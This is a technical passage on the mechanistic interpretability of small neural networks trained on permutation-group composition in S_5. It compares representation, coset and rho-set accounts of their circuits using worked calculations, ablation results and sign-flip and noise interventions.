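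The vector a appeared in both A and B, and it was nearly the same for every neuron of the irrep. The remaining vectors formed tight clusters. The centers of the clusters for the right input were the negatives of those for the left input, and the matrices of ρ permuted the centers. Up to scaling, a neuron therefore has the weights

w_l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, w_r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′, w_u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

where b and b′ are members of one ρ-set. Every pair (b, b′) has a neuron. Several neurons often share a pair, but their strengths then add up to the same total for each pair. Summing over the pairs gives the circuit

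f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{b,b′} bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU( bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′ )

A network can contain several of these circuits, one for each ρ-set it uses, and it sums their outputs. The five-vector circuit has 25 neurons and 9,000 weights. Once the irrep and ρ-set are chosen, its only free parameters are the four coordinates of a and the scaling.

### Why the sum depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹

The formula contains x, y and z separately, but a change of variables combines them. Let c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. Because the matrices are orthogonal, ρ(x⁻¹) is the transpose of ρ(x), so bᵀρ(x)a = cᵀa. Likewise aᵀρ(y)b′ = aᵀc′. The output weight becomes

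bᵀρ(z)b′ = cᵀρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)c′ = cᵀρ(g)c′

As b runs through the ρ-set, c runs through the same set in a different order, and the same goes for b′ and c′. The sum is therefore

f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{c,c′} cᵀρ(g)c′ · ReLU( aᵀ(c − c′) )

and only g depends on the input. Wu and colleagues call such a function bi-equivariant. Multiplying x on the left by h, or y on the right by h, moves the logits to different candidates without changing their values. The 120 logits for any input pair are thus a reordering of the 120 logits for (e, e), and the correct answer wins by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs.

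The argument requires that the matrices permute the vectors, that every pair be present with equal weight, and that all the neurons share a. If a varied from pair to pair, x and y would still appear inside the ReLU after the relabeling. Many of the networks that do not fit the account violate one of the last two conditions.

The ρ-set account and the representation account differ in which function of g the network computes. Bi-equivariance alone does not distinguish them, because the representation account's characters also depend only on g.

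### The standard irrep of S_5, worked out

Wu and colleagues do not work through a numerical case, so the numbers here are a direct calculation from their formula. Take the five simplex vectors as the ρ-set and let a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). The entries of a sum to zero, so a lies in the four-dimensional space of the standard irrep, and its dot product with b_k is its k-th entry a_k. For the pair (b_i, b_j), the pre-activation is then

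a_{x⁻¹(i)} − a_{y(j)}

and the output weight is −4/5 for candidates that send j to i and 1/5 for all others.

Consider the neuron with i = 1 and j = 5. Its left part depends on which object x sends to 1, and its right part on where y sends 5:

| Object k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left part, if x sends k to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right part, if y sends 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

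These are the values in the example neuron that Stander and colleagues use to explain their coset account, in which each neuron detects whether xy lies in one particular coset and the network finds the answer by combining these memberships. The left part is constant on the five right cosets of H_1, and the right part is constant on the five left cosets of H_5. The two parts cancel exactly when x sends y(5) to 1, which means that xy sends 5 to 1. (They write this condition as σ(1) = 5 because they use a different convention for products.) The permutations that send 5 to 1 form both a right coset of H_1 and a left coset of H_5, which Stander and colleagues call the shared coset. Whenever the neuron fires, xy is outside the shared coset, and the output weights favor the candidates outside it. Knowing whether xy sends j to i for each of the 25 pairs (i, j) is enough to identify xy.

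A single neuron of this kind is a poor detector of the shared coset. Of the 25 combinations of left and right values, five have a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative sum. Because the ReLU maps negative sums to zero, the neuron outputs zero on 60% of the input pairs, although xy is in the shared coset for only 20% of them. Stander and colleagues suggest that additional neurons recover the lost information, for example a second neuron with the opposite sign, since ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|.

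A complete ρ-set circuit does not need these extra neurons. Adding the 25 outputs, each multiplied by its output weight, gives

f = (1/5) Σ_{k,l} ReLU(a_k − a_l) − Σ_j ReLU(a_{x⁻¹(z(j))} − a_{y(j)})

The first sum does not depend on the input or the candidate. The positive differences between entries of a add up to 40, so this term equals 8. In the second sum, put l = y(j). Then x⁻¹(z(j)) = g(l), and

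f = 8 − Σ_l ReLU(a_{g(l)} − a_l) = 8 − ½ Σ_l |a_{g(l)} − a_l|

The last step holds because g only reorders the entries of a, so the five differences sum to zero and the positive ones add up to half of the total absolute value.

The same fact explains why one-sided detectors are enough. The five neurons with i = z(j) are the ones that count against a candidate z. If z is correct, all five have a pre-activation of zero. If z is wrong, their pre-activations are not all zero but still sum to zero, so at least one is positive and that neuron fires. The full list of logits is the same for every input pair:

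| Logit | Number of candidates | Example of g |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | identity (the correct answer) |
| 6 | 4 | swap of 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 12 | swap of 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 24 | swap of 1 and 4 |
| 0 | 35 | swap of 1 and 5 |
| −2 | 24 | swap of 1 and 5 together with swap of 2 and 3 |
| −4 | 20 | swap of 1 and 5 together with swap of 2 and 4 |

The standard character would give all ten swaps the same score. In this circuit, a swap's score falls from 6 to 0 as the distance between the two entries of *a* grows, although averaging over all directions of *a* would recover the character. The four highest-scoring wrong answers are single swaps of neighbors, so they have odd parity, and adding a sign circuit lowers all four scores.

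The calculation works for any a with five different entries. If two entries were equal, swapping those two objects would leave a unchanged, and a wrong answer would tie with the correct one. So the stabilizer of a must be {e}, while the vectors in the ρ-set need large stabilizers to keep the circuit small.

Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer has the highest logit for any a when the permutation matrices behind the ρ-set split into trivial parts and the irrep itself. For S_5 this covers the standard irrep and the 5-dimensional irrep built from the cosets of F_20. For the larger circuits, they argue heuristically that the correct answer avoids the largest penalties. The terms with c = c′ vanish because the ReLU is zero there, and at g = e those are the terms in which cᵀc′ is largest.

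They also express the logit as the sum of the products of matching entries of ρ(g) and a fixed matrix Z, which depends on a and the ρ-set. The trace in the representation account is the special case where Z is the identity matrix. The matrices ρ(g) all have the same length as vectors, so they lie on a sphere, and a hyperplane can separate ρ(e) from the others. The identity matrix gives one such hyperplane, and the trained networks use different ones.

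The sign irrep also fits the formula. Its ρ-set is {1, −1}, and with a = 1 the four pairs give the four-neuron circuit that Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues observed that the two neurons that respond to equal signs can have a different strength from the two that respond to opposite signs. This leaves an unwanted term proportional to the sign of z, and the output bias cancels it. In their account, the bias has no other function. The two-neuron version of the sign circuit is the case in which one strength is zero.

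### How the three properties are related

The accounts describe three different properties of a neuron's weight functions. A function f on the group is irrep-sparse if it is a linear combination of the matrix entries of one irrep. It is coset-concentrated if it is constant on the left or right cosets of some nontrivial subgroup. Wu and colleagues call f a projected ρ-set if f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b for some vector b with a nontrivial stabilizer.

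Every projected ρ-set is both irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated. It is irrep-sparse because aᵀρ(g)b = tr(ρ(g)baᵀ), which is a linear combination of the entries of ρ(g). It is coset-concentrated because if h is in the stabilizer of b, then ρ(gh)b = ρ(g)ρ(h)b = ρ(g)b, so aᵀρ(g)b is constant on each left coset of the stabilizer. By the same argument, the left weight bᵀρ(x)a is constant on each right coset of the stabilizer of b.

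Coset concentration on conjugate subgroups also follows, because a neuron's two vectors b and b′ are in the same ρ-set. This means b′ = ρ(g)b for some g, so the stabilizer of b′ is the conjugate of the stabilizer of b by g. In the worked example, the two stabilizers are H_5 and H_1.

Irrep sparsity does not imply coset concentration. The standard character is irrep-sparse and equals 4 only at the identity. If it were constant on the cosets of a subgroup H, it would equal 4 on all of H, since H is itself a coset and contains the identity, so H could contain no other element.

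Coset concentration does not imply irrep sparsity either. The function that equals 1 on the permutations sending j to i and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but it has both a trivial and a standard part. The corresponding functions for smaller subgroups, such as {e, swap of 1 and 2}, contain more irreps.

Wu and colleagues prove a converse, that a function with both properties is a projected ρ-set. Suppose f is constant on the left cosets of H. The group permutes these cosets, so each g acts as a permutation matrix P(g), with one basis vector for each coset. If u is the vector of f's values on the cosets and e_H is the basis vector for H, then f(g) = uᵀP(g)e_H. Splitting the permutation matrices into irreps splits f into one term for each irreducible block, and irrep sparsity leaves only the blocks for ρ. If there is one such block, f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b, where b is the projection of e_H onto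 that block. Every element of H fixes e_H and therefore b, so b has a nontrivial stabilizer.

The proof assumes that only one block can remain, which fails if ρ occurs more than once in the permutation matrices. A counterexample is the function that counts how many of the conditions g(3) = 1 and g(4) = 2 hold and subtracts 2/5. This function equals b_1ᵀρ(g)b_3 + b_2ᵀρ(g)b_4 for the standard irrep. It is irrep-sparse and constant on the left cosets of {e, swap of 1 and 2}, but its coefficient matrix has rank two, so it does not have the form aᵀρ(g)b.

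For S_5, the problem does not arise for subgroups with at most 15 cosets, such as H_i, F_20 and A_4, because no irrep occurs twice. The description of the trained neurons does not depend on the converse, because Wu and colleagues measured the rank of the coefficient matrices directly.

Even when the converse holds, it applies to each weight function separately. It does not imply that a neuron's three functions share their vectors, that all neurons use the same a, or that every pair is present. All the networks Wu and colleagues examined had both irrep sparsity and coset concentration, including those their account did not fit.

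### Whether the two earlier accounts describe the same computation

Stander and colleagues argued that the coset and representation accounts cannot be equivalent, because subgroups and irreps do not correspond one to one. One subgroup can involve several irreps, and there are far more subgroups than irreps. S_12, the group of permutations of twelve objects, has about 10.6 billion subgroups and 77 irreps.

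Stander and colleagues reported that neurons tied to D_10 (the ten symmetries of a pentagon), meaning neurons that concentrate on its cosets, used either of the two 5-dimensional irreps, depending on the run. The representation account treats these as two different circuits, but Stander and colleagues considered their behavior identical. They concluded that the irrep is probably unrelated to what the circuit does, although they could not explain why every coset circuit uses only one irrep.

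The ρ-set account weakens the counting argument. A vector b belongs to an irrep and also has a stabilizer, and neither determines the other. Within the standard irrep, b_1 and b_1 + b_2 have stabilizers of different sizes. The even permutations that fix object 1 are the stabilizer of b_1 in the sign-standard irrep, and they also fix b_1 in the standard irrep. If each of the two lists records one feature of the same vectors, we should therefore expect them not to match. The counting shows that one cannot translate each coset circuit into exactly one representation circuit, but both accounts can still be true of the same weights.

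The case of D_10 suggests that irrep and behavior are connected. In the 5-dimensional irrep (2,2,1), the vectors that D_10 fixes form a single line, and F_20, which contains D_10, fixes the same vectors. A function in this irrep that is constant on the left cosets of D_10 is therefore also constant on the left cosets of F_20, so it takes at most six values.

In the irrep (3,2), which is (2,2,1) times the sign, the odd elements of F_20 reverse that vector. The irrep's ρ-set consists of six vectors and their negatives, so the function can take twelve values. With a generic a and both neurons in their exact forms, the first neuron's pre-activation is zero when xy is in a coset of 20 elements, and the second neuron's is zero when xy is in a coset of 10.

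Stander and colleagues also found that the output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 0.814. For neurons whose subgroups were only conjugate, the average was −0.002, even though these neurons often used the same irrep. They inferred that the network groups neurons by coset and treats irreps and conjugacy classes separately.

The ρ-set formula gives nearly the same pattern. By Schur's orthogonality relations, the correlation between two neurons' output weights is the cosine between their b vectors times the cosine between their b′ vectors. In the 25-neuron standard circuit, this is −1/4 for two distinct neurons that share one vector and 1/16 for two that share neither. The average over all such pairs is about −0.04, although all 25 neurons use the same irrep and work together.

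These results support the coset account's description of single neurons, but they do not show how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues list three things that the coset account leaves open:

- Many choices of left and right values cancel on the shared coset, and some of them are nearly zero on many other inputs too, which would make the network perform badly.
- The output weights only have to be smaller on the coset than outside it, which leaves most of their values unspecified.
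- The account does not mention the output bias.

The representation account also needs correcting, because it has the network store every entry of ρ(x), which is sixteen numbers for the standard irrep. With a shared a, the left weights depend on x only through the vector ρ(x)a. For the standard irrep this vector has four entries, which are enough to identify x when the entries of a all differ. This fits the report by Stander and colleagues that they found lookup tables only for the sign irrep.

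Chughtai and colleagues described their embedding matrices as having rank 16 + 1, which a single shared a would not allow. But the variance shares they reported show only that the embeddings lie in the span of the 16-dimensional standard subspace and the sign direction. Embeddings that used just four of the sixteen dimensions would give the same shares.

The hidden layer does multiply matrices in a sense, but the product is not ρ(x)ρ(y). If one arranges the 25 activations of the worked example in a 5 × 5 table, with b_i for the rows and b_j for the columns, the table equals

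P(x) M P(y), where M_kl = ReLU(a_k − a_l)

and P is the permutation matrix. The representation account would require M to be the identity matrix, up to scale and an added constant. M always has zeros on its diagonal and, for this a, entries from 0 to 8 elsewhere. Averaged over all input pairs with the same product, the table becomes 2 − 2P(xy) in every entry. The activations therefore do contain ρ(xy), along with terms that depend on x and y in other ways.

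This also gives a way to test the circuit against the neuron measurements of Chughtai and colleagues, who could not fully explain their 12.1% residual. The variance shares of a neuron in the worked example follow from the entries of M:

| | ρ(x) | ρ(y) | ρ(xy) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Calculated for a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |

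The shares depend on a, and a very uneven choice such as (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) would give quite different ones. The evenly spaced values come from the example neuron of Stander and colleagues and were not adjusted to match the measured shares. The agreement does not prove that the main network has this circuit, but it shows that no extra mechanism is needed to explain the residual.

The two earlier accounts therefore describe the same weights incompletely, as Wu and colleagues argued, and they propose different algorithms. Their weakest specific claim is the middle step of the representation account, in which the network multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y). The coset account's claim that irreps are incidental to the circuit is also hard to defend, because the formula for the weights requires an irrep.

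### Why networks learn the standard irrep more often than its twin

Wu and colleagues used the sizes of the ρ-sets to explain why networks tend to learn the standard irrep rather than the sign-standard one, which Chughtai and colleagues had not expected. In the sign-standard irrep, an odd permutation negates the simplex vectors as well as permuting them, so that ρ(g)b_i = sgn(g)b_{g(i)}. Any ρ-set that contains b_1 must therefore contain all five simplex vectors and their negatives. The smallest complete circuit needs 10² = 100 of the 128 hidden neurons, compared with 5² = 25 for the standard irrep.

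| Irrep | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 2 | 4 (2 with the help of the bias) |
| standard | 5 | 25 |
| 5-dimensional (2,2,1) | 6 | 36 |
| sign-standard | 10 | 100 |
| 5-dimensional (3,2) | 10 | 100 |
| 6-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the irrep (3,2), but the stabilizer they give has 12 elements and therefore 10 cosets, so the set has 10 vectors.

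They report that ranking the irreps by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them, while ranking by dimension does not. The match is clearest at the two ends of the ranking. The sign and standard irreps, which networks learn most often, have the smallest sets. Networks never learned the 6-dimensional irrep, whose complete circuit would not fit into 128 neurons.

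The number of neurons required explains less for irreps in the middle of the range. The irrep (2,2,1) needs only 36 neurons, yet it appeared about as often as the sign-standard irrep, which needs 100. The number of neurons is probably one of several influences on which irreps a network learns.

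## Why matching logits and ablations did not decide the matter

Stander and colleagues sort the 2023 evidence for matrix multiplication into four claims: the logits correlate with characters, the embeddings and unembedding store irreps, the hidden layer contains ρ(xy), and ablating these parts destroys performance. They argue that most of this evidence fits a coset circuit equally well. One can check this by working out what the same measurements would give for a network with a different circuit.

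### Counting shared cosets gives the same scores as taking a trace

Take the 25 sets of permutations that send some object j to some object i, and score each candidate z by how many of these sets contain both xy and z. For each j, the product xy lies in exactly one of the five sets that start from j, the one with i = x(y(j)). The candidate z lies in that same set exactly when z(j) = x(y(j)). The score is therefore the number of objects on which z and xy agree. By the earlier fixed-point formula, this gives

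number of shared cosets = fixed points of g = χ_std(g) + 1.

The extra 1 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the network's probabilities. In the running example, the candidate x shares three sets with xy, one more than its standard score of 2.

The same argument works for any subgroup H. S_5 permutes the left cosets of H, and the number of shared sets is the trace of the permutation matrix of g, which is the sum of the characters of the irreps in the permutation representation. For F_20 the count is χ + 1, where χ is the character of the irrep (2,2,1). For A_5 it is the sign plus 1. For the 12-element subgroup that maps {1, 2} to itself, it is 1 plus two nontrivial characters, those of the standard irrep and of (3,2).

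Stander and colleagues prove a looser result, that such a count equals a constant plus a multiple of tr(Aρ(σ⁻¹)) and correlates with the character to the extent that the matrix A resembles a multiple of the identity. When the count weights all five conjugate subgroups H_1 to H_5 equally, A is exactly 30 times the identity and the correlation is perfect. A high logit similarity therefore cannot distinguish a network that multiplies matrices from one that counts cosets with equal weights.

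### What the characters leave out

A ρ-set circuit penalizes some disagreements more than others. With the five simplex vectors and a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), its logit is 8 − ½ Σ_l |a_{g(l)} − a_l|. None of the three papers compares this logit with the character, but the comparison follows directly from the formula of Wu and colleagues.

Average the logit over all 120 ways of assigning the five entries of a to the five objects. An object that g leaves in place contributes nothing. An object that g moves contributes the distance between two different entries, and over all assignments this distance averages 4, because the ten pairs of entries have distances that add up to 40. The average logit is therefore

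8 − ½ · 4 · (5 − fixed points of g) = 2 · (fixed points of g) − 2 = 2χ_std(g),

exactly twice the character.

For the single direction a, the match is much weaker. Over the 120 candidates, the logits have a mean of zero and a mean square of 7.6. The function 2χ_std has a mean square of 4, because an irreducible real character of S_5 has a mean square of 1. Since 2χ_std is the average of the logit over relabelings, the rest of the logit is uncorrelated with it. The character therefore explains 4/7.6, or about 53%, of the variance. This share varies with a but never exceeds about 57%, which it reaches when the two outer gaps between the sorted entries are 2.6 times as wide as the two inner ones.

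Chughtai and colleagues set aside 15% of the logit variance in their main network, treating it as a by-product of multiplying with ReLUs. In a ρ-set circuit, the leftover part is instead systematic. It depends on g in the same way for every input pair and reflects the direction a.

However, the main network does not fit the simplest version of this. Its logit similarities of 0.767 and 0.509 mean that the standard character explains 58.8% of the variance and the sign character 25.9%. Once the sign part is removed, the standard character explains at least 79% of the remaining variance. This is well above 57%, so the network cannot consist of a sign circuit and one exact five-vector circuit, whatever the value of a.

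Two complete circuits with different directions could reach that level. The pair (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) and (2, −4, 0, 4, −2) gives 80%, and 119 standard neurons are enough for both circuits. Wu and colleagues report that in networks where *a* varies between neurons, the vectors lie in a two-dimensional space, which is compatible with such a mixture. Nobody has checked whether the 2023 network contains one.

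A single direction closely fits another network in the 2023 paper. This network also learned only the sign and standard irreps, but the characters explained 59.25% of its logit variance. It can be modelled as one evenly spaced five-vector circuit plus the sign score with weight 1, the smallest weight at which no odd wrong answer scores higher than the best even wrong answer. The test loss of 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ then determines the overall scale of the logits, and two other numbers can be used as checks.

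| | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Logit variance explained by the two characters | 58.1% | 59.25% |
| Loss with only the ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁹ |

The spacing of a comes from Stander and colleagues' example neuron, so it was not adjusted to fit these values. One network is a small sample, and another circuit might produce similar numbers. Still, the representation account alone gives no reason for the characters to explain 59% of the variance in one network and 85% in another.

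### Why the ablations came out as they did

For a fixed candidate z and product xy, g equals x⁻¹ · z(xy)⁻¹ · x. Changing x while keeping the product the same therefore only conjugates g, which has the same effect on the logit as relabeling the entries of a. Averaging a ρ-set circuit's logits over the 120 input pairs with the same product gives 2χ_std.

Keeping only the ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer performs exactly this average. The correct answer then leads by 4 instead of 2, or by 6 instead of 4 with a sign score of weight 1, so the loss must fall. A ρ-set circuit would also improve if its neurons were replaced with exact entries of ρ(xy), because the replacement removes the unevenness that comes from a. The 70% fall in loss that Chughtai and colleagues saw after this replacement therefore supports matrix multiplication less strongly than it seemed to.

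The circuit accounts for their other main ablations too:

- Removing the ρ(x) and ρ(y) directions did not change the loss. In the 25-neuron circuit, the terms of a neuron's output that depend only on x are the same for all neurons with the same b, and the output weights of those neurons add up to zero. The terms that depend only on y cancel in the same way, so no logit changes.
- Removing both characters from the logits raised the loss to 7.60, which is worse than guessing. In the ρ-set circuit, the leftover logit is zero for the correct answer and averages zero over all candidates. With such logits the loss cannot be below the 4.79 of even guessing, and it is higher whenever they are uneven.

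If the network multiplied matrices exactly, nothing would remain after the second ablation and the loss would be 4.79. The representation account needs its ReLU by-products to explain the excess. The coset account does not specify the weights closely enough to predict any of these losses. But a ρ-set circuit also meets the coset account's description of a neuron, so results that fit a ρ-set circuit cannot rule out the coset account. The ablations show which irreps matter and that the part of the hidden layer that depends on xy carries the answer, but all the accounts accept both findings.

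### Matrices an observer can recover and matrices the network uses

To recover the standard matrices ρ(xy) from the hidden layer, Chughtai and colleagues treated each neuron as a list of 14,400 outputs, one for each input pair, and projected that list onto the 16 lists formed by the entries of ρ(xy). The projection combines the neuron's outputs on different inputs, in effect averaging over pairs with the same product. The network cannot do this, because it processes one pair at a time and its unembedding receives only the 128 activations for that pair.

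A stricter test is whether some fixed linear map turns the activations for a single pair into ρ(xy). In the 25-neuron circuit, apart from terms that depend on x alone or y alone, the activations contain the matrix ρ(x)Zρ(y), up to sign, where Z is the fixed matrix that Wu and colleagues derive from a and the ρ-set. By symmetry, the best linear map over all inputs can only rescale this matrix. For a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), it explains about 53% of the variance of ρ(xy), the same share as for the logits. The 2023 procedure would nevertheless return perfect matrices from this circuit.

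Even if a linear readout recovered ρ(xy) from a layer, later layers might ignore it or use it only as part of something else. In the ρ-set circuit, the unembedding compares ρ(z) with the whole of ρ(x)Zρ(y), including the part that is not proportional to ρ(xy). Ablating the ρ(xy) part greatly harms performance because that part favors the correct answer on every input. This shows that the network uses that part, but the network may never compute ρ(xy) separately from the rest.

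The sign irrep is the exception because its matrices are single numbers. Z is then a number too, and ρ(x)Zρ(y) is a multiple of ρ(xy), so the matrix an observer recovers is the one the network uses.

### The failed replication

Stander and colleagues report that, for every irrep except the sign, they found no evidence of a lookup table or of matrix multiplication in the linear layer. The two teams tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

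The 2023 lookup-table claim rests on the share of each weight matrix's variance that lies in an irrep's subspace. Stander and colleagues found the same concentration on specific irreps, but they attribute it to the cosets and reject the conclusion that the network stores the matrices. The variance shares are equally consistent with a network that stores a full table of ρ(x) and one that stores only the four numbers in ρ(x)a. For the sign irrep there is only one number to store, so both descriptions are correct.

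The 2023 result on matrix multiplication came from the projection over all inputs, which returns accurate matrices whether or not the layer computes them. The 2024 paper gives neither a procedure nor a threshold for its search, so it is difficult to judge how thorough the search was. Its negative result is still what one should expect from a ρ-set circuit, whose hidden layer holds ρ(x)Zρ(y) but not ρ(xy) on its own.

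### What the representation account does not predict

The strongest evidence that Stander and colleagues offer against the representation account is the concentration of the neurons on cosets. They measure it for a function f and a subgroup H by adding up the variance of f within each coset and dividing by its total variance:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f on one coset) / Var(f)

A function that is constant on each coset scores 0. Because the formula adds the variances instead of averaging them, a function unrelated to H scores roughly the number of cosets, which is six for F_20. The team searched all 156 subgroups of S_5 and all 1,455 of S_6 for the best match to each neuron. Across 128 networks trained on S_5 and 100 trained on S_6, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below 10⁻⁶.

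The concentration develops during training. One neuron's left input scored 2.96 for F_20 after 100,000 steps and less than 10⁻⁵ after 130,000 steps, while its total variance grew from 5.23 to 9.06.

The representation account allows this but gives no reason to expect it. A neuron may use any combination of the 16 standard matrix entries, and the combinations that are constant on the right cosets of a given H_i form only a four-dimensional subspace. A defender of the account could reply that the network stores single entries in a convenient basis. With b_1 to b_4 as the basis, the entry of ρ(x) in row r and column k is 1 if x sends k to r, −1 if x sends k to 5, and 0 otherwise. Such an entry is constant on the left cosets of H_k, so the network could show coset concentration and still multiply matrices.

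However, the details do not match. Single entries would be constant on left cosets in both inputs and would take three values. The trained neurons are constant on right cosets in the left input, and the example neuron takes five values.

Chughtai and colleagues had seen hints of the same structure. When they plotted their embeddings in two dimensions, the points clustered into cosets of a 12-element subgroup. The subgroup varied from run to run, and because the plotting method is random, they could not tell whether the pattern meant anything.

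The 2024 paper's other two arguments are weaker. The claim that D_10 neurons behave identically under either 5-dimensional irrep fails, because the two irreps allow a neuron different sets of values.

The correlations between output weights (81.4% within a coset, −0.2% within a conjugacy class) do even less to distinguish the accounts. Stander and colleagues presumably expected neurons that share an irrep to have similar output weights, but the representation account does not imply this. If one neuron contributes to one entry of ρ(xy) and another neuron to a different entry, their output weights follow different entries of ρ(z⁻¹). By Schur's orthogonality relations, two different entries of an orthogonal irrep have exactly zero correlation. Matrix multiplication would therefore also produce an average correlation near zero within a conjugacy class.

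The same-coset correlations also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.445 around a mean of 0.814. Since no correlation exceeds 1, some pairs must have correlations of −0.25 or lower. Sign neurons are one possible source of these negative correlations, because they all concentrate on A_5 but their output weights come in two opposite kinds.

### The constant part that is missing

The coset account has a gap too, because it does not explain why each neuron uses a single irrep. Stander and colleagues prove that a function constant on the cosets of H can involve only the irreps in the permutation representation on those cosets. Wu and colleagues point out that this representation always contains the trivial irrep, so a function on cosets can always include a constant, but the trained neurons do not include one. In the main 2023 network, the standard and sign subspaces together hold 99.95%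 of the variance of each embedding, leaving almost none for a constant part.

The example neuron shows how little the coset account implies about this. Adding 10 to each of its left values and subtracting 10 from each right value leaves every pre-activation unchanged, so the neuron detects the same coset, but it would then contain a large trivial part on each side. The penalty on large weights probably removes such constants, since they make the weights larger without changing what the neuron computes. A constant in the output weights is equally useless, because it shifts all 120 logits by the same amount.

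For the subgroups H_i and F_20, removing the constant part of a function on the cosets is enough to place it in a single irrep. The functions on the five cosets of H_i form a five-dimensional space, with one dimension from the trivial irrep and four from the standard one, so a function with no constant part lies in the standard irrep. Removing the constant part is not enough for other subgroups, such as the one that preserves {1, 2}. The functions on its ten cosets split into one trivial dimension, four standard ones and five from (3,2), so a neuron could mix the last two and still be constant on every coset.

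Stander and colleagues observe that the values on the cosets cancel all but one irrep, and suggest that this may happen because training tends to widen the margin of the correct answer. The ρ-set account describes the pattern more precisely, but its formula starts from a single irrep for each neuron, so it doesn't explain why neurons don't mix irreps either.

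## What the causal interventions could and could not show

Stander and colleagues argued that observing a trained network cannot settle how it works, because several theories can fit the same observations. They had already deleted the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They then altered the networks in ways for which the coset account suggests an outcome, and they write that only these experiments made them confident about the mechanism. The results cover 128 networks trained on S_5:

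| Change to the network | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| flip the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| flip the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 |
| flip the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 |
| replace the ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| add noise with mean 0 and width 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
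| add noise with mean 0 and width 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| add noise with mean 1 and width 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| add noise with mean −1 and width 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

The paper's text differs from this table in two places. It gives an accuracy of 0 for the embedding swap, and it puts the loss under the absolute value at about half the original, whereas in the table the loss falls by a factor of five million.

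The loss column also cannot be a plain average over the same inputs as the accuracy column. When a network answers wrongly, it gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Errors on 12% of inputs would make the average loss at least 0.083, but the table gives 0.029. The losses are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

### Swapping the embeddings

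Stander and colleagues expected the swap to fail because the two embeddings encode membership in different kinds of cosets. The representation and ρ-set accounts also imply that it would fail, since xy and yx usually differ in S_5.

The size of the failure suggests that the swap did not simply reverse the order of the inputs. Exchanging each neuron's whole left function w_l with its whole right function w_r has the same effect as feeding the network (y, x), so the network would answer yx with full confidence. That answer is correct for only the 840 of 14,400 pairs (5.8%) that commute, and the loss on the other pairs would be very large. The reported accuracy of 1% and loss of 4.76 are instead close to those of guessing evenly among 120 candidates (0.83% and 4.79).

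A likely reason is that the swap moved only the embedding matrices and left the linear layer in place. The weights trained on the left embedding then received the right one. The 256 numbers in an embedding have meaning only in relation to the weights that process them, so the swap would ruin a network whatever algorithm it used.

### Flipping signs

In the coset account, a neuron detects a coset by whether its left and right parts cancel. Flipping the signs of both parts preserves the cancellation and flipping only one destroys it, so Stander and colleagues predicted that the network would still work after the first change but fail after the second. They had already observed the cancellation in the pre-activations.

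The prediction for two flips does not quite follow from the behavior of a single neuron. Flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron's pre-activation swaps the inputs on which it fires with those on which it is silent. The network's answers stay the same only if other neurons compensate, and the coset account does not include a mechanism for this.

The representation account makes the same predictions more directly. Flipping the signs of both ρ(x) and ρ(y) leaves their product unchanged, because (−ρ(x))(−ρ(y)) = ρ(xy). Flipping only one gives −ρ(xy), which reverses the sign of every score and ranks the correct answer last.

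The ρ-set formula also implies both results. For any pre-activation u, ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u. The term −u is a function of x plus a function of y, and such terms cancel across a complete circuit, as they do when the ρ(x) and ρ(y) directions are ablated. Negating the pre-activations therefore leaves the logits exactly the same, which fits the identical losses in the table.

With one sign flipped, the five-vector circuit from the earlier example gives

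f = constant − ½ Σ_l |a_{g(l)} + a_l|.

Each absolute value is at most |a_{g(l)}| + |a_l|, and all five equal that bound when g = e. The correct answer therefore gets the lowest score for any direction a. For a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the circuit outputs x r y with high confidence, where r swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4. This never equals xy, so the accuracy is 0%.

All three accounts are therefore compatible with the sign results, and the losses do not favor any one of them. Scaled to the baseline loss, the calculated loss after one flip is about 49 for the evenly spaced circuit with a sign score of weight 1, and about 37 for a pure trace score with the main 2023 network's mixture of standard and sign characters. Both are well above the reported 22.4, but the 128 networks use various mixtures of irreps, so neither calculation describes their average well.

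### Adding noise

The noise conditions test the claim that many pre-activations lie close to zero. Noise with mean 1 lowered accuracy to 88%, while noise with mean −1 lowered it only to 98%. Stander and colleagues concluded that the circuit needs zero as its threshold for deciding membership. Their description implies that the noise enters before the ReLU.

Any ReLU network with many pre-activations near zero would show this asymmetry, because noise passes only through active neurons. If a neuron's pre-activation should be zero, noise with mean 1 activates it 84% of the time and gives its output a variance of 0.75, compared with 16% and 0.07 for noise with mean −1. Positive noise therefore reaches the logits through many more neurons.

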